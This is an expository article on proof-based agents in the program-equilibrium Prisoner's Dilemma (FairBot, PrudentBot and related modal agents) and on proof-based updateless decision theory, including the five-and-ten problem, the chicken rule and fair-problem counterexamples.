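The answer is no for agents with nested boxes. The agent □□Q cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. It is unexploitable because PA is sound, and it cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem. Yet PrudentBot defects against this agent, even though it cooperates with FairBot. Against DefectBot, the agent's formula becomes □□⊥, so PA+1 would again have to prove its own consistency to show that the agent defects, which it cannot do.

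## Judging one such agent better than another

PrudentBot does as well as FairBot against DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, and better against CooperateBot. But no program does at least as well as every other program against every opponent. For any program X, there is an opponent that defects if its input is the exact text of X and cooperates otherwise. X gets at most 1 from this opponent, while every other program that defects gets 3. More generally, as Barasz and colleagues observe, an opponent can reward or punish any feature of an agent's code. The economists Luca Anderlini and David Canning published related impossibility results for games between Turing machines in 1990 and 1992.

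This opponent reacts to wording, so it is not a modal agent. Modal agents respond only to behaviour, but there are obstacles to having a best agent among them too.

### TrollBot

TrollBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot:

[TB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(DB) = C].

CooperateBot gets 2 from TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get only 1, because they sensibly defect against DefectBot.

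If two modal agents X and Y act differently against some modal agent W, then some third agent cooperates with X and defects against Y. Suppose X cooperates with W and Y defects. For a large enough n, PA+n proves that X cooperates with W. Let Z be the agent that cooperates exactly when PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W. Then Z cooperates with X and defects against Y. An agent that instead looks for a proof that its opponent defects against W will cooperate with Y and defect against X. So no modal agent can be best against every opponent, because some third agent can always punish it for what it does in another match.

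Under a weaker standard, an agent would be optimal if it made the right decision in each match, even if that decision led to punishment in other matches. Modal agents cannot always meet this standard either.

### JustBot

JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, regardless of what X does against JustBot. The best reply is therefore to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot, which gives a payoff of 3. A program that recognises FairBot by its text can do this.

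JustBot and FairBot both cooperate with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so they make the same move against every opponent. This makes them behaviourally equivalent, and a modal agent must treat them alike. PrudentBot, for example, cooperates with both and gets a payoff of 2 against each.

### WaitFairBot

A modal agent's formula can distinguish only finitely many levels, and some opponents start to cooperate too late for it to notice. For each number K there is an agent WaitFairBot with delay K, defined by

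[WFB(X) = C] ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [X(WFB) = C]).

The first part is false at levels 0 to K, so WaitFairBot defects at those levels whatever its opponent does. The second part does not depend on the levels below K. So from level K+1 on, WaitFairBot cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every earlier level from K up.

The table shows WaitFairBot with K = 2 playing against the ordinary FairBot and against a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+3 and so ignores levels 0 to 2.

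| Level | WaitFairBot against FairBot | FairBot | WaitFairBot against FairBot with PA+3 | FairBot with PA+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C | D | C |
| 1 | D | D | D | C |
| 2 | D | D | D | C |
| 3 | D | D | C | C |
| 4 | D | D | C | C |

The ordinary FairBot defects at level 2 because WaitFairBot defected at levels 0 and 1. WaitFairBot needed FairBot to cooperate at level 2, so it never cooperates. The FairBot with PA+3 succeeds, but fails in the same way once K is 3 or more.

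Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot has such a limit. Suppose X is such an agent and defects against DefectBot at every level from n on, and let K ≥ n. X's move at level K depends only on what its opponent did at lower levels, where WaitFairBot defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does. So X defects against WaitFairBot at level K, and WaitFairBot then defects against X at every later level.

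An agent could cooperate by default with opponents it cannot predict. But in the online discussion of the preprint by Barasz and colleagues, a reply to this suggestion pointed out that it would encourage programmers to write unpredictable programs that defect. Another reader worried that defecting by default would mean defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter, but a complicated agent can still be predictable in a particular match. For example, one variant of FairBot alternates between looking for a proof that its opponent cooperates and a proof that its opponent defects, in stronger and stronger theories, and acts on the first proof it finds. FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with this variant, since it acts at once on a proof in a weak theory.

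### UnfairBot

A reader of the preprint added another obstacle. UnfairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent defects against it. DefectBot therefore gets 3 from UnfairBot, the highest possible payoff, while the most that any program can get from FairBot is 2. No modal agent gets both payoffs, because it would have to cooperate with FairBot and defect against UnfairBot at every level. The obstacle comes entirely from level 0, where all boxed formulas are true and a modal agent therefore makes the same move against both bots.

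These obstacles don't rule out a useful definition of optimality, and Barasz and colleagues leave the question open. They suggest allowing formulas that quantify over agents. An agent could then cooperate if it proved both that its opponent cooperates with it and that no program can exploit the opponent. Such formulas would avoid these obstacles but might introduce others, and the proofs would be harder.

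### Is it right to exploit CooperateBot?

The preference for PrudentBot over FairBot depends on the claim that one should defect against CooperateBot. The main example supporting this claim is the cold virus that "cooperates" by staying mild. Barasz and colleagues add that agents in the real world are not labelled as such. Things from viruses to governments behave as if they had goals, and almost any of them could count as a CooperateBot, given a broad enough idea of what they might have done instead. Binmore argued in the 1980s that rational play should include the ability to exploit an opponent's mistakes. He compared a theory without it to a bridge expert who usually loses, but explains that the play was correct and would have won if the others had played correctly too.

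Many people feel that someone who cooperates unconditionally deserves cooperation. Even a player who doesn't care about CooperateBot can have a selfish reason to cooperate with it, because other agents may base their moves on how the player treats it.

A reader of the preprint gave the example of pseudo tit-for-tat, a family of programs indexed by N. The program with N = 0 is CooperateBot. Each program with a higher N simulates its opponent playing against the program with N − 1 and copies the opponent's move in that simulation. The table gives the payoffs of three agents against this family.

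| Agent | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Defects only against CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Compared with FairBot, PrudentBot gains 1 by exploiting CooperateBot and loses 1 against each of the others. If a fraction q of opponents have N ≥ 1 and the rest are CooperateBots, PrudentBot averages 3 − 2q and FairBot averages 2, so FairBot is better when q is above one half. A commenter in the discussion defended PrudentBot on the grounds that CooperateBots occur naturally and pseudo tit-for-tat programs are not common enough to change the decision. Another reader called the frequency of such opponents an empirical question.

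Barasz and colleagues consider PrudentBot good enough, given the opponents they expect an agent to meet. They expect some opponents whose actions do not depend on predictions, such as CooperateBot, and some whose actions depend on predictions in a sensible way, such as FairBot. They do not expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. They had no formal version of this argument.

PrudentBot can also defect against an agent that would have cooperated in return. The ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PA+1 cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot, and PrudentBot therefore defects against it. PrudentBot then averages 1 + 2ε, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation whenever ε is below one half. Oesterheld fixes this by having PrudentBot search for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most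 1 − ε, the two cooperate.

### Doing without a third party

PrudentBot's second check is about how its opponent would play against DefectBot, a match that is not taking place. A real opponent shown DefectBot's code instead of PrudentBot's might notice something odd and behave differently. This was one motive for the agent that uses a weak theory and a strong one, and considers only the match it is playing. Its drawback is that it and FairBot defect against each other.

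It is not obvious which of the two is to blame. In the discussion of the preprint, a reader proposed another agent with the same drawback. It cooperates if PA proves that its cooperation implies the opponent's, and does not prove that its defection implies the opponent's cooperation. The reader argued that FairBot is at fault because it unfairly punishes agents for what they would do to an inconsistent FairBot. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone, and defecting against it would be correct. The proposed agent defects in that case but is otherwise willing to cooperate. FairBot cannot rule out that PA is inconsistent, so it finds no proof that the agent cooperates, and defects. The reply was that a good decision theory should still cooperate with FairBot, but the only support given was intuition.

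Someone else objected that there is no special reason to treat FairBot as the standard. Two CliqueBots also form an equilibrium with a payoff of 2 each, and so do many other pairs of programs.

### Judging agents by how they spread

Another way to rank agents is to let them reproduce in proportion to their scores. A reader suggested that TrollBots would nearly disappear from almost any diverse starting population, which would justify ignoring them. Someone replied that the researchers had tried for some time, without success, to find a satisfactory formal way to set such agents aside.

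CliqueBot, the most brittle program, does best by the evolutionary standard. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot gets 2 from everyone, just as a FairBot does, so CooperateBots can multiply by chance. Once there are enough of them, DefectBots can spread by exploiting them. A population of identical CliqueBots is more stable, because any newcomer gets at most 1 from them while they get 2 from each other.

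Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that PrudentBots could eliminate CooperateBots, which would make it harder for DefectBot to survive. Suppose a fraction x of a population are PrudentBots and nearly all the rest are FairBots. A CooperateBot averages about 2(1 − x), while the others average about 2, so CooperateBots decline whenever x is above zero. But FairBots and PrudentBots do equally well against each other, so when CooperateBots are absent, chance alone could eliminate the PrudentBots. PrudentBot also needs more computing time than FairBot because it does more proof search. Critch and colleagues propose studying these dynamics with computing time included in the payoffs.

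### What the theorems say about real agents

Barasz and colleagues do not yet think their results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Their agents exchange source code with perfect reliability, and may need intractably long computations even when they search only for proofs of limited length. People can sometimes read each other well, but Barasz and colleagues see only the slightest analogy between people and modal agents. They think governments and corporations may be closer, though applying the theorems to them would not be straightforward. They take the theorems to show that a decision theory that handles such cases sensibly is possible, but not that it is practical.

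When the preprint appeared, LessWrong was running a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's code. A commenter discussing the preprint advised against entering a modal agent that searches through proofs, because it would always run out of time before finding the ones it needed. A tournament in which players submitted modal formulas would be feasible, since the organisers could compute the results level by level.

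### More actions and several fair outcomes

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious outcome for two fair agents to aim at. Critch and colleagues add a third action, encroachment, which is more tempting than defection and more harmful to the other player. The game is the same for both players, so the table gives the payoffs of only one:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Opponent encroaches |
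|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Encroach | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A sensible agent would try for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and encroach only if both attempts failed. Critch and colleagues call this agent CDEBot. They ask for a version whose proof searches are bounded and which reaches mutual defection with an agent that encroaches unless it proves its opponent defects. This is difficult because CDEBot's second search matters only if its first fails, and it is hard to prove that a search fails.

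The difficulty remains even with unlimited proof search. Suppose CDEBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects if PA+1 proves that its opponent defects. At level 0 it cooperates, so an opponent that uses PA cannot prove that CDEBot defects, and both encroach. If the opponent uses PA+1, which ignores level 0, both defect.

Other games have several outcomes that fair agents might aim at, and the players may disagree about which is best. Suppose one agent does its part in outcome A if it proves that the other will too, and the second agent does the same for outcome B. Neither finds a proof, and both fall back on something worse. An agent can avoid this by also accepting the other's favourite outcome, but an opponent that can read its code may then insist on that outcome. Barasz and colleagues write that the natural analogues of FairBot and PrudentBot turn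 any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game, without showing how to resolve it.

Most research on proof-based FairBots considers only deterministic programs. Oesterheld mentions a 2017 post by Alex Mennen as an exception. The post defines modal agents for any finite game, with one formula for each action, and shows that they can do better or worse than ordinary players.

In matching pennies, each of two players chooses heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Ordinary players have an equilibrium in which both choose at random. If the players must submit deterministic modal agents, there is no equilibrium, even if they choose their agents at random. A modal agent always settles on one action after finitely many levels, so for any finite set of modal agents, there is another that beats them all. At each level up to some high limit, this agent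 plays the action that would have beaten its opponent's previous move, and it stops changing after that. A player who randomises over infinitely many agents still chooses from some finite set with probability as close to 1 as one likes, so the other player can always find an agent that wins almost every time.

Another example changes one payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that defecting against a cooperator pays 10 instead of 3. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium with 2 each. But if both players tossed a coin between CooperateBot and DefectBot, they would average 3.25, and taking turns to be exploited would give them 5. Modal agents can arrange those turns without communicating. The first player chooses at random between agents X₁ and X₂, and the second between Y₁ and Y₂, with these payoffs:

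| | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| X₂ | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |

The agents use level 0 as a signal. X₁ cooperates there and X₂ defects. Y₁ ends up cooperating if it finds cooperation at level 0, and Y₂ if it finds defection. The first player's agent then does the opposite of the second player's. Each player averages 5, and neither can change the odds by favouring one of their two agents.

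These four agents are not in equilibrium, since DefectBot exploits both X₁ and X₂. Mennen's post repairs this with an infinite sequence of agents, each of which also checks how its opponent behaves against the earlier ones. There is then an equilibrium that gives each player 5, but the players have to use agents of unlimited rank. With any fixed limit on rank, no equilibrium gives either player more than 2.

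If modal agents may randomise their moves, every finite game has an equilibrium, since each agent can ignore the other agents and play its part in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The post leaves open whether there is always an equilibrium for which no other combination of strategies would be better for everyone.

Games with three or more players also raise the problem of coalitions. Suppose three pirates each propose a division of ten gold coins, and a division takes effect if at least two of them propose it. Whatever the division, some pair could do better by agreeing to share the remaining pirate's coins. This remains true when modal agents make the proposals, with or without randomisation. Oesterheld also notes that none of the robust approaches to cooperation is enough to prove Tennenholtz's general theorem about which payoffs programs can reach in equilibrium in games with any number of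 players. Tennenholtz's proof uses programs that compare each other's text, as CliqueBot does.

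## Designing an agent that chooses by proving what its actions lead to

FairBot and PrudentBot are rules for a single game. A more general agent would take the source code of any environment and a ranking of possible outcomes, and work out which of its actions leads to the best outcome. *Towards a New Decision Theory* left open how such an agent should estimate the consequences of its output. The proof-based version of updateless decision theory (UDT) uses formal proofs to do this.

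### Searching for proofs about one's own actions

Slepnev described the first such agent in 2010, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The world is a program that calls the agent and returns a number, the utility. The agent, which has the source code of both programs, looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns A, then the world returns U". It picks the largest U it found and returns the corresponding A. In Newcomb's problem, short proofs show that taking one box implies $1,000,000 and taking both implies $1,000, so the agent takes one.

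Slepnev claimed credit only for the formalisation. It built on Dai's theory, Vladimir Nesov's idea of ambient control, and the earlier timeless decision theory of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI.

It is odd that this works, because the agent is deterministic and will take only one of the actions it considers. The premise that it takes any other action is false, and a false premise implies anything. Slepnev explains that the agent acts on only one of the implications it proves. That implication is true because the theory proves nothing false, and the agent makes its premise true by acting on it, so the agent gets the utility U.

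If the maximum proof length is large enough, the agent also cannot prove two different utilities for the same action. Suppose it did. Together these would prove that it does not take the action, from which it could prove that the action leads to any utility, including one higher than every other. It would then take the action, so the theory would have proved something false. As a reader of the post worked out, the agent cannot use this argument itself to rule out its other actions, because the argument assumes that the theory is consistent, which the theory cannot prove.

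The design's weak point is the maximum proof length, an arbitrary number in the agent's code. The programmer can't determine from the world program how large it should be. An agent with a halting oracle doesn't need this limit, but if it asks the oracle about possible utilities one at a time and stops at the first provable one for each action, the argument above no longer applies.

### The five-and-ten problem

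Fallenstein was the first to point out that proofs about actions the agent won't take could mislead it. In the standard example, an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how it can end up with $5.

For each action, the agent checks the possible amounts in a fixed order and stops at the first one that PA proves the action leads to. It then takes the action with the larger amount. Suppose it checks $5 first for taking the $5, and $0 first for taking the $10. The following argument then works in PA.

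1. Taking the $5 provably leads to $5, and the agent checks this amount first, so it assigns $5 to that action.
2. Suppose it is provable that the agent takes the $5. Then it is provable that the agent does not take the $10, and therefore that if it takes the $10, it gets $0.
3. The agent checks $0 first when considering the $10, so it assigns $0 to that action.
4. Since $5 is more than $0, the agent takes the $5.

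Steps 2 to 4 derive "the agent takes the $5" from "it is provable that the agent takes the $5". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the $5, so the agent takes it. The problem reduces to f ↔ □f, where f means that the agent takes the $5. This makes f Henkin's sentence, which is true.

The proof that taking the $10 leads to nothing is spurious, meaning it is valid only because the agent provably does not take the $10. The agent makes no logical mistake, but the implication is true only because the agent relied on it.

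Step 3 requires PA to prove the order in which the agent searches for proofs, because a proof can exist without being the first one the agent finds. If a proof's existence always implied that the agent finds it first, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

An agent can also go wrong when its proofs come from an outside source. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that checks a proof it is given and takes the recommended action if the proof is valid. A malicious supplier can give this agent a spurious proof that passes the check.

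A similar problem arises for an agent that uses probabilities. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent confident that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that action 2 implies a payoff of 5. It then takes action 2, which makes both implications true. Scoring the agent by how much probability it assigns to false statements would therefore reveal nothing wrong with its beliefs.

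### The chicken rule

In April 2011 Nesov proposed a remedy: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Later that year, when Slepnev suggested giving the agent an oracle, Nesov pointed out that the rule worked much better with one. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* combines the rule with the oracle. It uses S as its formal theory and proceeds as follows.

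1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for every action, find a utility that S proves the action leads to. If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest utility.

The first step is the chicken rule, also called playing chicken with the universe. If S is sound, the agent never carries out this step, because doing so would make a theorem of S false. But the rule ensures that S cannot prove that the agent will not take a given action, and every spurious proof depends on such a proof.

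In Newcomb's problem, S proves from the world's source code that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking two boxes leads to $1,000. Suppose S also proved that taking one box leads to $42. Then S would prove that the agent does not take one box, and the chicken rule would make the agent take one box. S would have proved something false, which is impossible if S is sound. So the agent finds only the two correct utilities and takes one box. S cannot prove that it proves no other utilities, because an inconsistent theory would prove all of them, so S would be proving its own consistency.

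At level 0 of the chain, everything is provable, so the chicken rule makes the agent take the first action it checks. At level 1, it is no longer provable that the agent does not take that action, but it is still provable that the agent takes none of the others, so it takes the next one. With m actions, the agent takes a different action at each of the levels 0 to m−1. From level m on, no action is provably ruled out, so the agent chooses in the ordinary way. The table compares the agent from the five-and-ten problem with one that also has the chicken rule.

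| Level | Without the chicken rule | With the chicken rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 | $5 |
| 1 | $5 | $10 |
| 2 | $5 | $10 |
| 3 | $5 | $10 |

At level 1 the rule makes the agent take the $10. This refutes the claim that taking the $10 leads to nothing, so from level 2 on the agent compares the correct amounts.

The chicken rule also blocks spurious proofs that rely on something correlated with the action. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it. If PA proved that the agent will picture only a 5, and that it would picture a 10 before taking the $10, then PA would also prove that the agent does not take the $10, and the rule would apply.

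Nesov also described a version that does not need an oracle but requires the programmer to know L, an upper bound on the length of the genuine proofs about each action. If there were also a spurious proof within that bound about some action, combining it with the genuine one would give a proof, not much longer than 2L, that the agent does not take the action. So the agent only has to apply the chicken rule to proofs up to about that length, and it can then trust the first result it finds for each action.

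Readers of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested other ways to exclude spurious implications, such as rejecting an implication if there is a shorter proof that its premise is false. Slepnev replied that someone could tamper with the formal theory to make some proofs longer than others, so the agent's behaviour would depend on details of the proof system that nobody knows how to reason about in general.

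Another suggestion was to give the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action has probability zero. Slepnev objected that this works only if all copies of the agent act at random together, which is unrealistic in cases like the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent and the predictor's copy of it act at random independently, and that the agent normally takes both boxes. When the agent occasionally takes one box at random, the copy will almost certainly have taken both, so the opaque box will be empty. Taking one box then looks like a mistake, and the agent continues to take both.

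### Modal UDT

Slepnev formulated modal UDT in provability logic in 2014, and Fallenstein developed it further. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looking for an action that provably leads to each. It takes the first such action it finds, or a default action if there is none. The Haskell function that computes the agent's behaviour follows the same procedure. Modal UDT has no separate chicken rule.

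Write aᵢ for "the agent takes action i" and uⱼ for "outcome j occurs", with u₁ the best outcome. The agent checks the pairs (j, i) in the order (1, 1), (1, 2), …, (2, 1), (2, 2) and so on. For any action i other than the default,

aᵢ ↔ ⋁ⱼ [ □(aᵢ → uⱼ) ∧ ⋀ ¬□(aᵢ′ → uⱼ′) ],

where the conjunction ⋀ runs over all pairs (j′, i′) that come before (j, i). In words, the agent takes action i exactly when some pair that contains i is the first to pass the test. The formula for the default action has an extra clause, joined by "or", which says that no pair passes. Either no pair passes or exactly one is the first to do so, so the agent always takes exactly one action. The formulas mention the agent's own actions on the right-hand side, but only inside boxes, so the fixed point theorem applies.

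Modal UDT considers an outcome only after failing to find a proof that some action leads to a better one. When it acts on an implication from an action to an outcome, the implication is true and the agent makes its premise true by taking the action, so it gets that outcome. A spurious proof that an action leads to a bad outcome can't deter the agent from that action, because the agent would already have found an equally spurious proof that the same action leads to the best outcome.

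In the five-and-ten problem, modal UDT first looks for an action that provably leads to $10. Suppose it checks taking the $5 first. That action provably leads to $10 only if the agent provably does not take the $5. That condition holds only at level 0, so the agent takes the $5 there. From level 1 on, the agent goes on to check whether taking the $10 provably leads to $10. It does, so the agent takes the $10.

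Modal UDT can still encounter spurious proofs. Suppose it considers the $10 first. The first implication it checks is then provable at every level, so PA proves that the agent takes the $10. It follows that PA also proves that taking the $5 leads to $10, to $0 or to anything else. These proofs are spurious but harmless, because the agent already gets $10.

Either there are no spurious proofs or the agent gets the best outcome on its list. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, it also proves that taking that action implies the best outcome. So at least one pair with the best outcome passes the test, and the agent acts on the first such pair. Because PA is sound, the agent then gets that outcome.

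**The order of the actions.** If several actions provably lead to the same outcome, the agent takes the first. The order can also affect what is provable. Suppose the agent can take either a certain $5 or a closed box that contains $10 if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise. PA is consistent, so the box contains $10. The table shows what modal UDT does for two orders of the actions and, in the last column, with a stronger theory.

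| Level | PA, box first | PA, $5 first | PA+1, box first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | box | $5 | box |
| 1 | $5 | box | box |
| 2 | $5 | box | box |
| 3 | $5 | box | box |

If the agent considers the box first, it takes the box at level 0, where PA is inconsistent and the box is empty. PA therefore cannot prove that taking the box leads to $10, and the agent takes the $5. If the agent considers the $5 first, it takes the $5 at level 0, so level 0 is not a counterexample to the claim that taking the box leads to $10. PA then proves this claim, even though it cannot prove that the box contains $10.

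A programmer cannot rely on picking an order that works, but can give the agent a stronger theory. An agent that uses PA+1 ignores level 0 and takes the box in either order. Fallenstein proved that for any problem whose outcome provably depends only on the action, some true theory of this kind lets modal UDT get the best available outcome.

**The default action.** If PA proves what each action leads to, some pair always passes the test and the agent never needs the default. In other environments, such proofs may not exist. Slepnev's earlier agent gives up in that case, treating the environment as unfair, while modal UDT takes the default so that its action is always defined. The design gives no reason to prefer one default over another.

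### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent

When the predictor runs the agent, only two of the four payoffs in Newcomb's problem are possible: $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. Modal UDT still checks $1,001,000 first, because it is the largest payoff in the table. Let a mean that the agent takes one box, and suppose it considers taking one box before taking both. The results of its first three checks determine what it does.

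1. Does PA prove that taking one box leads to $1,001,000? Since that outcome is impossible, this means □¬a. If so, take one box.
2. Does PA prove that taking two boxes leads to $1,001,000? This means □a. If so, take two boxes.
3. Does PA prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000? This means □(a → a), which is always true. So take one box.

The condition for taking one box is therefore a ↔ (□¬a ∨ ¬□a), which gives this table.

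| Level | □¬a | □a | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | one box |
| 1 | false | true | two boxes |
| 2 | false | false | one box |
| 3 | false | false | one box |

At level 0 the answer to the agent's first question is yes, so it takes one box. At level 1 it is provable that the agent takes one box. It is therefore also provable that taking two boxes would lead to any outcome, including $1,001,000, so the agent takes two. From level 2 on, neither action provably leads to $1,001,000, so the agent goes on to its third question, takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

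The first two questions have the same effect as the chicken rule. An action provably leads to an impossible outcome only if the agent provably does not take it, and in that case modal UDT takes it. The same happens in any environment with an unattainable outcome at the top of the list. Including such an outcome also makes the agent harder to predict. PA+2 proves that the agent takes one box, but PA and PA+1 do not, because the agent takes two at level 1. If the programmer left the impossible outcomes off the list, the agent would take one box at every level and PA could prove it. The agent gets $1,000,000 either way, but the difference matters if the predictor looks for a proof instead of running the agent.

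The Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy works the same way. The highest payoff, 3, is impossible because the agent would have to defect while its copy cooperated. The three questions and the table are the same, with cooperation in place of taking one box, so the agent cooperates and gets 2.

### Why some form of the rule is necessary

Benson-Tilsen asked which search orders are safe for an agent that assigns one amount to each action, as in the five-and-ten problem. The environment's response depends only on the action, and PA can prove what each action leads to. The agent can therefore assign an action only its true amount or the first amount it checks. If PA proves that an action leads to a wrong amount, it also proves that the agent does not take that action. PA then proves, for every amount, that if the agent takes the action, it gets that amount, so the agent stops at the first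 one it checks.

The agent's choice depends entirely on these two numbers for each action. Suppose it starts with $100 for the $10 and $0 for the $5. It takes the $10, as it should. But if the $5 is replaced with $20, the agent still compares $100 with $0 at level 0 and takes the $10. At level 1 it is provable that the agent does not take the $20, so it assigns $0 to the $20 and takes the $10 again. It does the same at every later level, so it never gets the $20.

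If there is no upper limit on the possible amounts, any finite starting amount is unsafe. Suppose action A has the lowest starting amount. In some environment, another action leads to slightly more than that amount, and the agent will ignore A however much A is worth. Benson-Tilsen concludes that the agent must start every search with a symbol that counts as larger than any number. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent assigns this symbol to that action and then takes an action that has the symbol, which is another form of the chicken rule. If there is a highest possible amount, starting every search with that amount has the same effect, much as modal UDT starts with the best outcome.

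Benson-Tilsen later extended the result to any agent that learns about its environment only by asking whether PA proves that a given action leads to a given outcome. The agent can use the answers in any way, but it must choose an action whatever they are. Again there are finitely many actions and no upper limit on the outcomes. If the agent gets the best available outcome in every environment that simply assigns an outcome to each action, then it must use the chicken rule on every action and then take the action with the best provable outcome.

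The levels show why. At level 0 every action provably leads to every outcome, and the agent takes some action x. At level 1 only the correct outcome is provable for x, while every outcome is still provable for the other actions. If the agent takes x again, the same outcomes are provable at level 2, so it takes x there and at every later level. Its choice then doesn't depend on what the other actions lead to, and it would still take x if one of them led to a far better outcome. To avoid this, the agent must take a new action at each level until it has taken them all. The order can vary, but only in response to the outcomes of the actions it has already taken. If there were a best possible outcome and x led to it, the agent could safely stop at x, which is the case where modal UDT's spurious proofs are harmless.

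The rule has drawbacks despite these results. Benson-Tilsen calls it not wholly satisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge on purpose. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own source code would keep the rule. And the rule is hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities, where the corresponding problem is conditioning on an action that has probability zero. The obvious counterpart is to immediately take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this might only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal amount.

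Both results also assume that PA can prove what each action leads to. This assumption often fails when the environment contains another agent that searches for proofs. PA cannot prove its own consistency, and if PA were inconsistent, the other agent would find a proof of whatever it looked for. PA may therefore be unable to prove how that agent responds. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev described games between identical agents with identical payoffs as trivial and games between different agents as moderately difficult, and wrote that "we have no foothold at all" on games between players with different payoffs.

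## Proving that the agent gets the best available outcome

Benson-Tilsen's results about the chicken rule assume that PA can prove what each action leads to. Fallenstein asked how well modal UDT does when the outcome still depends only on the action, but PA may be unable to prove which outcome follows. In November 2014, Fallenstein published two theorems about such problems that seem to conflict. The first is that every modal decision theory does worse than some simple rival on at least one such problem. The second is that for every such problem, some version of modal UDT gets the best outcome that any agent can get.

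### Problems where only the action matters

A theorem about getting the best outcome has to exclude some environments. For example, a predictor might leave a box empty whenever it recognises a particular decision theory, whatever the theory recommends. For this reason *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which defends a close relative of UDT, grants that no theory can outperform all others in all settings. It proposes the more modest aim of matching or outperforming every rival on "fair" problems, which reward and punish agents only for their actions. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard.

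Provability logic allows a precise definition. Write **a** and **b** for two lists of action formulas, and **a** ↔ **b** for the claim that corresponding formulas in the lists have the same truth value. A decision problem **P** is provably extensional if

GL ⊢ (**a** ↔ **b**) → (**P**(**a**) ↔ **P**(**b**)).

In words, two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, however they arrived at it.

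One might expect GL to prove this for every problem, since provably equivalent formulas can replace each other even inside boxes. But the definition assumes only that the formulas are equivalent, not that this is provable. Suppose a predictor fills a box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. One agent takes one box unconditionally, so its formula is ⊤. Another takes one box exactly when PA is consistent, so its formula is ¬□⊥. Both take one box, but only the first finds it full. If the problem were provably extensional, GL would prove

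(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥),

which simplifies to ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥. That is false by Gödel's second theorem. In the chain of levels, the formula fails at level 1. The two agents act alike there, but they acted differently at level 0, and the predictor's box depends on level 0.

If every slot for the agent's action is outside all boxes, the condition is a tautology and the problem is provably extensional. Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, where the environment runs the agent, is an example. Conversely, every provably extensional problem is equivalent to one of this form. Let χ(i) be the constant agent that always takes action i, so that its list has ⊤ in position i and ⊥ everywhere else. Any agent **A** that takes action i agrees with χ(i) and so gets the same outcome. Outcome j therefore occurs exactly when

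(A₁ ∧ Pⱼ(χ(1))) ∨ … ∨ (Aₘ ∧ Pⱼ(χ(m))).

A provably extensional problem amounts to a table that lists the outcome of each action. The entries Pⱼ(χ(i)) are closed formulas that may contain boxes, so the table can depend on facts that PA cannot prove, such as PA's own consistency. The agent may therefore be unable to work out what its actions lead to, even though the outcome depends only on the action and not on how the agent chooses it.

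### A fair problem for any agent to fail

In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the LessWrong user drnickbone noticed that fairness in this sense does not guarantee that a good theory wins. The example is aimed at Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT). Omega announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty otherwise, so it doesn't need to know anything about the agent that is actually choosing. The other box contains $1,000 as usual. A TDT agent reasons that its own choice must match the simulated one, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the simulated agent took one box, and can safely take both for $1,001,000.

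Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a simpler way to construct a counterexample to any decision theory, here called XDT. The agent must take exactly one of two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $2,000 if XDT does not permit taking it in this problem, and nothing if XDT does. If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If XDT recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If XDT permits both, the opaque box is empty, and a theory that requires taking the transparent box does at least as well as XDT and sometimes better.

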